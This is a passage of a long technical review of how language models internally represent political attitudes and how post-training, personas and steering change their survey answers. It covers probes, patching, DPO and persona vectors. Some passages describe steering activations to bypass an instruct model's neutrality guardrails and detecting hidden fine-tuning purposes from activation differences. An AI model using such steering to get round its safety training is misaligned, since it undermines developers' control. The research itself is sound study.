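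The result for race combined with ideology also mixes an attribute the model encodes poorly with one that may strongly affect its answers. The weak correlation could come mostly from race and the causal effect mostly from ideology. Patching between groups that differ only in ideology would test this.

The table also shows that the head's correlation with the survey changes once the prompt contains an opinion question. It falls from 0.67 to 0.10 for education with income and rises from 0.33 to 0.49 for race with religion, which then has the highest value. So Mistral mostly arranges different attributes best when it answers a question than when it reads only an identity. Robbani checked whether this change explains the weak link with causal effects, but the new values were also almost uncorrelated with those effects (0.03 across the six pairs of attributes).

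Patching the layer 11 head alone never moved the answers significantly in the right direction. For race with religion, it moved them slightly in the wrong direction in all 12 pairs. When Robbani shuffled the numbers in the patched vector, the answers changed twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the shift in the wrong direction wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. A head that reflects survey opinion well can therefore be a poor place to intervene.

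### A baseline that ignores the group

Robbani also trained probes on Mistral's activations at the answer position, much as Jahanparast and colleagues did. The probes' predictions were 22% to 30% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. This supports the finding that activations contain more information about survey answers than the output shows.

The probes look less impressive next to a simple baseline. To predict group *i*'s answers to a question, it averages the real answers of the other *n* − 1 groups to the same question:

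$$\hat p_i^{(q)} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} p_j^{(q)}$$

This *group-blind baseline* gives nearly the same prediction for every group, yet it was more accurate than every probe. These are the average Wasserstein distances to the real answers for groups defined by age and party:

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.300 |
| Probe | 0.211 |
| Group-blind baseline | 0.133 |

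A good prediction therefore depends mostly on the typical answer to the question and much less on who is answering. The probe's advantage over the model could come entirely from predicting that typical answer better.

To separate the two, Robbani tested how well each method ranked the groups by opinion on a single question. Random sampling in the survey caps the achievable correlation at 0.81 to 0.86. Probes on all of layer 11 reached 0.02 to 0.07, and the model's own answers reached 0.06 to 0.11. By this measure, probing the activations revealed no more about differences between groups than the answers did.

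That is consistent with the high correlations between distances, which average over hundreds of questions. The model may encode that young Democrats and old Republicans differ a lot overall without clearly encoding how they differ on a particular tax. A probe trained on more data might also find distinctions that this one missed.

The baseline doesn't refute Jahanparast and colleagues, because the two papers tested different kinds of generalisation. Robbani trained probes on some groups' answers and tested them on a new group's answers to the same questions. Jahanparast and colleagues tested their probes on new questions, so there were no other groups' answers to average. A probe that does well on new questions must use information about the question from the activations. But it could still succeed by predicting the national average for each question, so the headline improvement doesn't show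 how much the model encodes about each of the 22 groups. Checking how well the probe ranks the groups within each new question would show this.

### Why steering looks stronger in one paper

Jahanparast and colleagues report that changing group features alters the model's outputs and brings them closer to a chosen group or further from it. This sounds like much stronger evidence of use than Robbani's. The papers differ in what they changed and what they counted as success, with the steering details for the first again coming from Papernotes:

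| | Jahanparast and colleagues | Robbani |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 22, defined by one attribute | 169, defined by two |
| What they changed | Selected features of attention heads | The output of all heads in a layer |
| Layers | Mainly 9 to 18 together | One at a time |
| Strength | 5 to 25 times the natural value | Natural value |
| Target | Apparently the model's own answer for the other group | The other group's survey answers |

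Jahanparast and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each layer's attention heads and looked for features that respond to one group. Some features were active almost only when the prompt named that group. A feature for Protestants might detect only the word "Protestant", so its selectivity alone doesn't show that it represents Protestants' opinions. To steer from one group to another, they switched off the first group's features and inserted amplified values of the second group's. They used a fifth of the data to choose the amount of amplification and measured the effect on the rest.

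Papernotes gives their measure of success as

$$1 - \frac{KL(\hat\pi_2,\, \tilde\pi_{1 \to 2})}{KL(\hat\pi_2,\, \hat\pi_1)}$$

where $\hat\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_2$ are the predicted distributions for the two groups and $\tilde\pi_{1 \to 2}$ is the answer after steering. The score is 1 if steering the first group's prompt fully reproduces the second group's distribution. It averaged 0.44 over 17 directions, with 0.94 for steering from people without a high school diploma to college graduates.

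If these are the model's own distributions, as the notation suggests, a tiny change can produce a high score. Suppose a model gives democracy 70% for one group and 72% for the other. Steering that raises the first figure to 71% would score 0.75. The score would be the same sort of measure as Robbani's 41% and 42%, which also compare an intervention with a full change of identity. The interventions in the two papers may therefore be similarly effective relative to what the prompt can do. Robbani adds that, in Mistral, the prompt itself barely improves the accuracy of the answers.

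Amplification probably explains part of the difference too, but a stronger patch doesn't reliably have a stronger effect. When Robbani multiplied the change by five, the model's answers moved away from the survey results for all three pairs of attributes tested. Robbani suggests this pushed the activations into states the model never produces, whereas changing sparse features may keep them closer to normal.

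The papers' results also differ on which attributes matter. Jahanparast and colleagues found education and income the easiest to steer, but Robbani found no significant effect from patching the two together. Robbani's only robust effect involved ideology, which Jahanparast and colleagues left out of their steering tests because its features weren't selective enough.

A search for selective features can miss information that the model uses. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), steering showed that information about race affected a model's credit decisions, yet sparse autoencoders found no features for race. The paper suggests that the information may be spread across many features, or that its autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

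Robbani's finding of weak use also applies only to the probabilities of answer letters. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 economic questions in free text, then used another model to match the answers to the survey's options. In three base models, the distances between six groups' answers correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with the real distances, and the differences were about 70% as large as in the survey. Four of the six groups were political, and Mistral was not among the models. Still, identity can clearly shape a model's answers, and the letter format may hide some of its effect.

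### Same information, different answers

If a model's answers reflect only part of what it encodes, two models that encode the same opinions could still answer differently because they turn those opinions into answers in different ways. For survey answers, this is an inference, since neither Jahanparast and colleagues nor Robbani tested whether such a difference explains why two models disagree.

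The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let *e* be a group's support for democracy over the economy as a model encodes it, on the logit scale. It is 0.8 for younger Democrats and −0.4 for older Republicans in all three models below. Each model's logit gap is *we* + *b*, with a weight *w* and a constant *b* as in the tax example:

| | *w* | *b* | Younger Democrats | Older Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
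| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 69% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 83% |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 82% | 81% |

A probe would decode the same opinions from each model. Model 2 has an offset like that of Qwen3 0.6B on the logic task, and subtracting 2 from its gaps would give Model 1's answers. Model 3's answers barely change with the group, as Robbani found in Mistral. Subtracting a constant would bring both answers to about 50%, but the groups would still be only one or two points apart.

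The logic task provides the closest evidence that real models can differ this way. Probes separated valid from invalid conclusions almost equally well in Qwen3 0.6B and 8B (0.96 and 0.99). But when Villuri and colleagues restricted the answers to "YES" and "NO", the smaller model was right 50% of the time and the larger one 94%. Across 90 combinations of five models and different prompts, accuracy depended mostly on the size of the offset.

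The evidence is thinner for opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B to estimate groups' answer distributions, and the two versions' average errors were nearly identical (0.605 and 0.603). When the same models answered as individual respondents, the errors were 0.415 for the base version and 0.573 for the instruct version. On the estimates, an even split would have had a lower error (0.582) than either version, so the two may have performed equally well because neither could do the task, not because they encode the same information about opinions.

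A direct test would begin with two models that disagree on a set of survey questions. Researchers would train the same kind of probe on each model and compare the probes' predictions on questions left out of training. If the probes agreed much more closely than the models' answers did, it would be plausible that the models differ in how they turn internal representations into answers. It wouldn't be certain, because training both probes on the same survey data also makes their predictions more alike.

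Two versions of one model, A and B, allow a stronger test, since their residual streams usually share coordinates. Researchers could pass A's final residual stream through B's unembedding. If this gave B's answers, the disagreement would come from the unembedding. If it gave A's answers, the disagreement would have arisen earlier, either in what the model encodes about opinions or in how its layers turn an opinion into an answer letter.

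## What post-training changes in expressed attitudes

Comparing a base model with its instruct version is the cleanest available test of where an expressed attitude comes from. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so if both receive the same prompt, any difference between their answers must come from post-training.

That condition is hard to meet. Instruct models normally receive their input in a *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models have not learned to answer in this format, so researchers usually give them plain text to continue.

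### How post-training works

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the responses in a collection of example dialogues. Developers then often train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, one that raters preferred (*y<sub>w</sub>*) and one that they rejected (*y<sub>l</sub>*). A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

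$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives a response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred response's probability grows by a larger factor than the rejected one's. If both responses support immigration, making the model more supportive raises both probabilities by about the same factor and barely changes the loss. Preference training therefore does little to change an attitude directly unless the preferred and rejected responses differ in stance.

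*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed both stages in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects that depended on the training data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. A model can thus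 learn to give neutral or supportive answers from dialogues meant only to teach it to follow instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard data changes attitudes little, because the paired responses rarely differ in stance, but their own figures include some larger changes. With one popular dataset, support on climate change rose by 20 points under one preference method and 27 under another. The share of neutral responses fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of method and topic they list. When they built pairs that differed in stance, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points.

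### Three ways to shift an attitude

Post-training could give a model new political content, for example by changing where it places a tax proposal between left and right. This would change the position *s* in the formula gap = *b* − *ws*. It could also change the *read-out*, meaning how later layers turn that position into an answer, which would change the weight *w* or the constant *b*. Or it could teach the model a norm of neutrality, so that it declines to take sides whatever it encodes. This would move probability to a third kind of answer, which the formula doesn't include.

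These invented figures show how a model might respond to a proposal to tax the rich:

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Support if neutral is not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54% | 36% | 10% | 60% |
| After new content or a new read-out | 72% | 18% | 10% | 80% |
| After a norm of neutrality | 12% | 8% | 80% | 60% |

Post-training can change a model's survey answers by changing what the model represents or how it turns those representations into answers. Both changes can produce the same answers, so researchers need to examine the model's internals to tell them apart. If a model has learned to stay neutral, this is obvious in free text but may not show in a survey that offers no neutral option.

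### Does post-training create the lean?

OLMo 3 is well suited to this question because its training data is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, asked several checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version about 239 policy statements from European voting guides. They varied the wording and collected 2,160 answers per statement. The base model already leaned the same way as the later checkpoints on all eight policy issues, mostly to the left, though two of its stances were not statistically significant. Post-training mainly made the stances stronger.

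The training data may explain why. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data and 4.5 in its preference data, although a smaller share of those documents was political (about 2.5%, against 5.4%).

Ceron and colleagues also report that the stances in a dataset correlate strongly with those of the model trained on it, at 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on eight issues and the pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would probably correlate well even with data it wasn't trained on. Base models also follow survey instructions poorly, which could make their stances look weak even if post-training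 added nothing political.

Post-training can shift attitudes in different directions in different models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that when social norms conflicted with personal preferences, instruction tuning made Llama more likely, and Qwen slightly more likely, to favour the preference, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to favour the norm. Two base models with similar attitudes could therefore differ more after post-training.

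### Partisan scores before and after

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of a model's internals before and after post-training. It compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling (training on the best of several of the model's own responses). Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", along with non-political ones about evolution or cooking a steak. Tam scored each prompt's partisanship by the position of its layer 18 activation along the direction learned earlier from congressional tweets, with positive values for Republican.

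| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500, 1.253 | −0.011, 0.388 |
| Different SAE features active across the prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five features with partisan policy content | Active on some prompts | Never active |

The two models also continued the prompts differently. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The instruct model described the think tank from an outside perspective, explained the healthcare proposal, and answered the abortion prompt with arguments for and against.

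Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but compresses the signal along it and cuts its connection to the output. On this account, the model's neutrality is superficial, and a suitable intervention could remove it.

The compression doesn't depend on one extreme prompt. The Heritage Foundation's score of 1.253 accounts for nearly 30% of the base model's variance, but without it the standard deviation would still be about 0.20. The meaning of the base model's scores is less clear, because Tam learned the direction only on the instruct model. Tam warns in a footnote that these scores shouldn't be read as partisan.

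In the instruct model, Republican tweets scored 0.080 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation is 12 standard deviations above that average, more than any plausible degree of partisanship would explain.

A mismatch between the models could widen the spread by itself. In the earlier example, a trained probe recovered the party signal *p* from activations (*p* + *t*, *t*) by subtracting the topic signal *t*. If the base model encodes the topic slightly differently, as (*p* + *t*, 0.5*t*), the same subtraction leaves *p* + 0.5*t*. The base model's scores would then vary more from prompt to prompt, even though both models encode the party in the same way. The feature counts have a similar problem, because the five policy features have the same index numbers as in Tam's earlier dictionary, which was fitted to the instruct model.

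### The same words in different formats

The format of the prompts may matter even more. The base model completed Tam's sentences, while the instruct model began new ones ("Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform"), as it would if the sentence had arrived as a user's message. Tam doesn't state the prompt format or which token position the activations came from. If the instruct model received a chat template and Tam used the last position, its activations came from the same special token for all 84 prompts, whereas the base model's came from the last word of each sentence, such as "be", "was" or "promotes".

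This difference alone could produce much of the pattern in the table. Activations at an identical token, where the model is about to begin a reply, should resemble each other more than activations at different words. They should therefore vary less along almost any direction and involve fewer different features. One feature contributed the most to the instruct model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts. It responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, and Tam interprets it as a sign of the assistant's style that happens to be more common in Republican tweets. That explains well why a model with neutral text gets positive scores, but the feature's dominance is also consistent with measuring activations just before a formal reply starts.

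Some of this would still be a real effect of post-training. Laubrock cites work with crosscoders suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the template's tokens. To separate the template's effect from a change in how the model represents politics, researchers could give both models the prompts with and without the template, and fit a separate probe for each model. If the instruct model's scores stayed compressed on plain text, the case for such a change would be much stronger.

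### Is the path to the output severed?

For causal evidence, Tam steered the base and instruct models along single SAE features, adding multiples of each feature's direction at layer 18 on 12 prompts. Steering along a feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described their aims. Steering along a feature for progressive advocacy also changed the base model's text much more than the instruct model's.

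Tam notes that these pushes moved both models' partisan scores by the same amount, and takes this to show that the representation still responds while the output doesn't. But the equal shifts follow from arithmetic, since adding a fixed vector to an activation moves it the same distance along a fixed direction in any model.

A fully severed path would also contradict the results in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam steered the same instruct model with pushes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length. This produced partisan text on many of 150 prompts, including "a nightmare for taxpayers" for Medicare for All. Tam argues that such steering bypasses the guardrails, but if moving an activation along the partisan direction changes the text, a path from that direction to the output still exists.

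Two differences between the experiments could reconcile the results. The successful pushes followed the full partisan direction, while the failed ones followed single features. The score shifts imply that the two policy features have cosine similarities of about 0.12 and −0.11 with the full direction, so a push along either feature moves the activation only about an eighth or a ninth as far along the partisan direction as an equal push along the direction itself. The format also seems to have differed. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the instruct model continued the sentences as a base model would, and it may be much easier to steer when it isn't writing as an assistant.

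*The Neutral Mask* includes the full direction as a control but reports only how far it moved the scores, not what the model wrote. If the model's text was partisan, the single features were probably too narrow or too weak, whereas if it was balanced, the assistant format would be the more likely source of the resistance. In either case, "harder to trigger" describes the evidence better than "severed".

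### Neutrality and forced choice

Tam uses the instruct model's balanced answers to explain why other studies find a left lean. Most of those studies force the model to agree or disagree, which rules out the balanced answer it would otherwise give. The format may therefore produce the lean, because when the model has to choose, it happens to pick answers that the tests score as progressive.

This fits what Röttger and colleagues found when they compared multiple choice with free text. But *The Neutral Mask* contains no forced-choice questions, so it doesn't test this explanation. Forcing a choice also can't account for the direction of the lean, because a model with no preference would choose each side about equally often once the order and labels of the options were balanced. In the invented example above, forced choice reveals a 60% preference that neutral answers had hidden, and that preference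 was there before post-training.

A study that did offer a neutral option found that models often took sides anyway. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. They had models say whether they supported a post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure, and compared three base models with their instruct versions:

| | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, instruct | Agreement when taking sides, base | Agreement when taking sides, instruct |
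|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

The last two columns show how consistent a model's answers were across five wordings of the question, leaving out neutral and unsure answers. Post-training made all three models more neutral, which supports the idea of a learned norm. Yet Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that gave Tam balanced text on every political prompt, chose the neutral option only about one time in nine. Its neutrality seems to depend heavily on the task, since a model can complete an open sentence about abortion with an overview, but a question about whether it supports a particular post calls for a verdict.

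The norm may also be easy to disturb. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained models to favour teams from either the coasts or the South, on the hypothesis that their politics would follow the region. Both versions' political answers differed from the original model's, but in no clear partisan direction. One explanation the paper offers is that the training taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. The fine-tuned models were also less coherent, so some of the new answers may be noise.

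### Answering for other people

Neutrality in an assistant's own voice doesn't make it neutral when it plays someone else. Grief-Albert and colleagues put their economic questions to three base models and their post-trained versions, which either answered as individual respondents or estimated the opinion distribution directly. These are the average Wasserstein distances to the real distributions:

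| | Answering, base | Answering, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made all three models worse at answering as respondents but made the two larger ones clearly better at estimating, so it can't simply have erased what the models encode about public opinion.

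The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between the six groups to about twice their real size, whereas the base models understated them. Stereotyping could explain this, but so could a loss of variety. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a tax, a difference of 20 points. If a model exaggerates each group's majority, giving 80% and 20%, the difference grows to 60 points, even though the model has encoded nothing new about either group. The post-trained models did produce more repetitive texts, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5.

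Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may answer as an assistant imitating a respondent, so the same character shapes every answer. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training reduces variety in general. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it has a format problem like Tam's. The base models continued an interview, while the post-trained models were instructed to play a participant. The comparison therefore shows which model does better in its usual format, but it doesn't show how the change in weights affects answers to identical prompts.

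### Changes in the read-out

Studies of judgments other than attitudes give better evidence on what post-training changes inside models. In six model pairs, Laubrock compared what probes could read from the activations with what the models answered. Post-training made the answers worse at telling human-written from AI-written texts, lowering *d′* (the distance between the two classes in standard deviations) by 0.34 on average. But it made the answers better at telling true from false negated statements. Probes could separate these almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until post-training.

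Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed. By analogy, a few thousand political examples might determine how a model uses its left-right distinction while a probe's accuracy stays the same. Nobody seems to have tried this with survey questions.

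*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. It used the same wording for the base and instruct versions, though only the instruct version had a chat template. Heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt were already present in the base model, and post-training strengthened them. Heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. The ten strongest opinion heads in early layers of the instruct model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). That probably overstates the change, because these heads were chosen for their strength in the instruct model. Across all the early heads, the effect increased by about a third (a fitted slope of 1.33).

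A 2026 probing study of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases seems to show the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each decision rested on five principles, such as free expression and due process. Probes were then trained to predict these scores from the activations of models that had just read the facts and a question about how to rule. In most instruct models, the probes did better than at least 99% of probes trained on shuffled scores, but in the base models they didn't reliably beat chance. Qwen2.5 32B was an exception, as its instruct version had a weaker result than its base version.

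This is only weak evidence that post-training adds new content. With 49 cases and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can easily miss information that is there. The study also probed only the last token of the prompt. An instruct model is likely to represent the relevant principles there because it is about to answer, but a base model may be about to continue the document in some other way, and it might hold the same information at the words describing the case. The causal evidence is also thin, because copying activations from the instruct version made the base model name the intended principles as the instruct version did in only one model, Gemma 2 27B.

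### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to discover what a model had learned without knowing its training data. They ran a model from before and after fine-tuning on *N* = 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions *j*:

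$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

They then inserted this difference into a prompt that makes the model name related words, and used it to steer the model's text. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts were not about baking.

To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% when it could also send the models five prompts. Without the activation differences, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a largely correct and detailed description for 30% of the models with the differences, compared with 1% without them.

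The method would probably reveal the subject of a narrow political fine-tune, but it might not show which side the model was trained to favor. One of the test models had learned a false fact about abortion in Kansas, but for models trained on false facts, identifying the subject was enough to count as a success. A model trained on essays for higher taxes and one trained on essays against them might both yield the word "tax". To tell them apart, researchers would have to steer each model and check whether its text favors or opposes higher taxes.

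A political lean from ordinary post-training would be much harder to find. The traces seem to come from overfitting to data all about one subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened them considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Only about 2.5% of the documents in OLMo 3's post-training data lean politically, so unrelated texts outnumber political ones by roughly 40 to 1.

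The subject of the training data also doesn't always show which attitudes will change. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on narrow preferences, including tastes in music, shifted its ideology in unrelated areas. Activation differences from such a model might reveal only the training on music and miss the ideological shift.

Researchers could measure the method's limits by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on dialogues that are identical except for a small share of answers, which would lean left for one copy and right for the other. They could then raise that share until they could tell from the activation differences which copy was which, and check whether the copies' survey answers had already diverged at a smaller share.

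## How the assumed speaker and user change the answer

A survey prompt rarely specifies who is answering or who is asking. An instruct model answers as the assistant character it learned in post-training, and it may infer something about the user from the wording. Two models could therefore give different answers because they play different characters or assume different users, even if their answers would match once the prompt specified both.

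### Directions for a character

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the *persona vector*, the most common way to represent a character trait inside a model. It is a steering direction computed from automatically produced examples. As *PERSONA* (2026) describes the method, a language model receives a description of a trait and writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. It also writes a scoring guide and 40 questions, half for computing the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers under both kinds of prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Each answer's activation at a given layer is the residual stream averaged over the answer's tokens. As with other steering directions, the vector at that layer is the average activation over the answers that show the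 trait minus the average over those that don't.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used such vectors to compare the default characters of Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as "natural" if the model already showed it strongly (a rating of at least 70) and steering added little, and as "steerable" if it started lower and steering raised it by at least 10 points. Of 19 general traits such as humour, optimism and sarcasm, 3 were natural in Qwen and 16 were steerable. In gpt-oss, 7 were natural, 7 were steerable and 4 hardly responded to steering. For the remaining trait, "evil", gpt-oss refused to write any examples.

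The default character of gpt-oss therefore looks more fixed. But gpt-oss also rated both models' answers, including its own. Steering can also add at most 5 points to a trait that already scores 95. None of the traits was political.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction that separates a model's default character from all the others it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per role and 240 questions. That made 1,200 answers per role, from which a judge model removed those that didn't fit the role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The *assistant axis* is the average activation in these default answers minus the average over the *R* roles that the model fully played:

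$$a_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_\ell^{\,(r)}$$

The direction along which the roles differ most was similar to this axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Separately trained models have different coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along that direction instead of the vectors themselves. These positions correlated at more than 0.92 for every pair of models, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts near the other.

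The three assistants differed, though. The traits closest to the default included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. These labels come from the top five of 240 traits, so they are only a rough description.

Fully played roles never mention being an AI, so the axis might partly measure whether the model mentions being one. It seems to capture more than that, because when Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose.

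The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for code or editing kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A survey question about abortion or religion might also move models away from their default, some more than others, but Lu and colleagues didn't test political topics.

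### What a political viewpoint rearranges

Persona vectors and the assistant axis treat a character as something that the model adds to its activations. If a persona only added the same vector *p* to every activation, the differences between activations would stay the same:

$$(h_{\text{good}} + p) - (h_{\text{bad}} + p) = h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{bad}}$$

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that these differences do change. They told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican", and compared the results with an empty system prompt and a request to respond as a helpful AI assistant. Under each condition *c*, they asked about thousands of common words in five ways, such as "What does 'lawyer' mean to you?", and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 24 of 32. They then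 built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposite words:

$$a_{f,c} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(h_c(\text{pos}_{f,j}) - h_c(\text{neg}_{f,j})\right)$$

With no system prompt, the liberal–conservative axis was almost unrelated to the good–bad axis. "Liberal" pointed towards "good" under the liberal persona (a cosine similarity of 0.39) and towards "bad" under the conservative persona (−0.47). Alignments between axes that named neither liberals nor conservatives also changed. "Hard" was more closely aligned with "strong" under the conservative persona (0.55 against 0.26), and "collective" was aligned with "strong" under the liberal persona (0.35) but hardly at all under the conservative one.

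The pattern was similar in seven other instruct models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Across the 528 pairs of axes, the differences between the two personas correlated at 0.84 on average between models. These differences also correlated at 0.64 with differences between word representations trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. So these models seem to rearrange their concepts in similar ways when they play an American partisan. That makes the rearrangement an unlikely source of disagreement between them, though their defaults could still differ.

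Kozlowski and colleagues also pushed activations along one axis and measured how the model's ratings changed on another, for example whether a push towards "soft" made it rate words as more "good". Where a pair of axes aligned differently under the two personas, the side effects of these pushes tended to differ in the same direction (a correlation of 0.69). In the formula gap = *b* − *ws*, a persona may therefore change the weight *w* as well as the position *s*. The change in weight is less certain than the change in the axes, because each persona had its own version of every axis and the pushes may have differed too.

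Finally, they trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them to controversial ones. The probes remained accurate on ordinary statements, except in one case, where accuracy fell to 88%. For actions that conservatives would probably defend, the median probability that the three types of probe assigned to "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. A morality probe therefore partly measures what the current speaker would approve of.

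These activations come from just before the model replies, so they may reflect the upcoming reply as much as a changed understanding of the statement. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over all tokens after the system prompt, the changes between axes kept their pattern but were about half as large.

Personas also seem to shift questionnaire answers by different amounts in different languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models five Argentine political personas in English, Spanish and French. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear differences between languages by default but did under four of the personas, while Mistral Large showed clear differences only by default. This is weak evidence of a real change, because a difference can pass a significance threshold in one condition and miss it in another by chance, but the pattern would be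 unexpected if each persona shifted all languages equally.

### Preferences that follow the persona

The political probes discussed earlier mostly show that a model can tell the two sides apart. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 research report, looks for something closer to an attitude, a signal for what the current speaker favours. The researchers repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks and let it choose which to complete. From choices among 10,000 tasks, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones, they estimated a score μ for each task such that

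$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A task that scores 0.5 higher than another wins 69% of the time.

They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations in layer 31 of 62, at the marker that opens the model's turn. Each prompt contained only one task. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the scores of new tasks, and at 0.82 when the topic was missing from training. A text encoder given only the wording of the tasks reached 0.35 on missing topics, so subject matter explains only part of the result.

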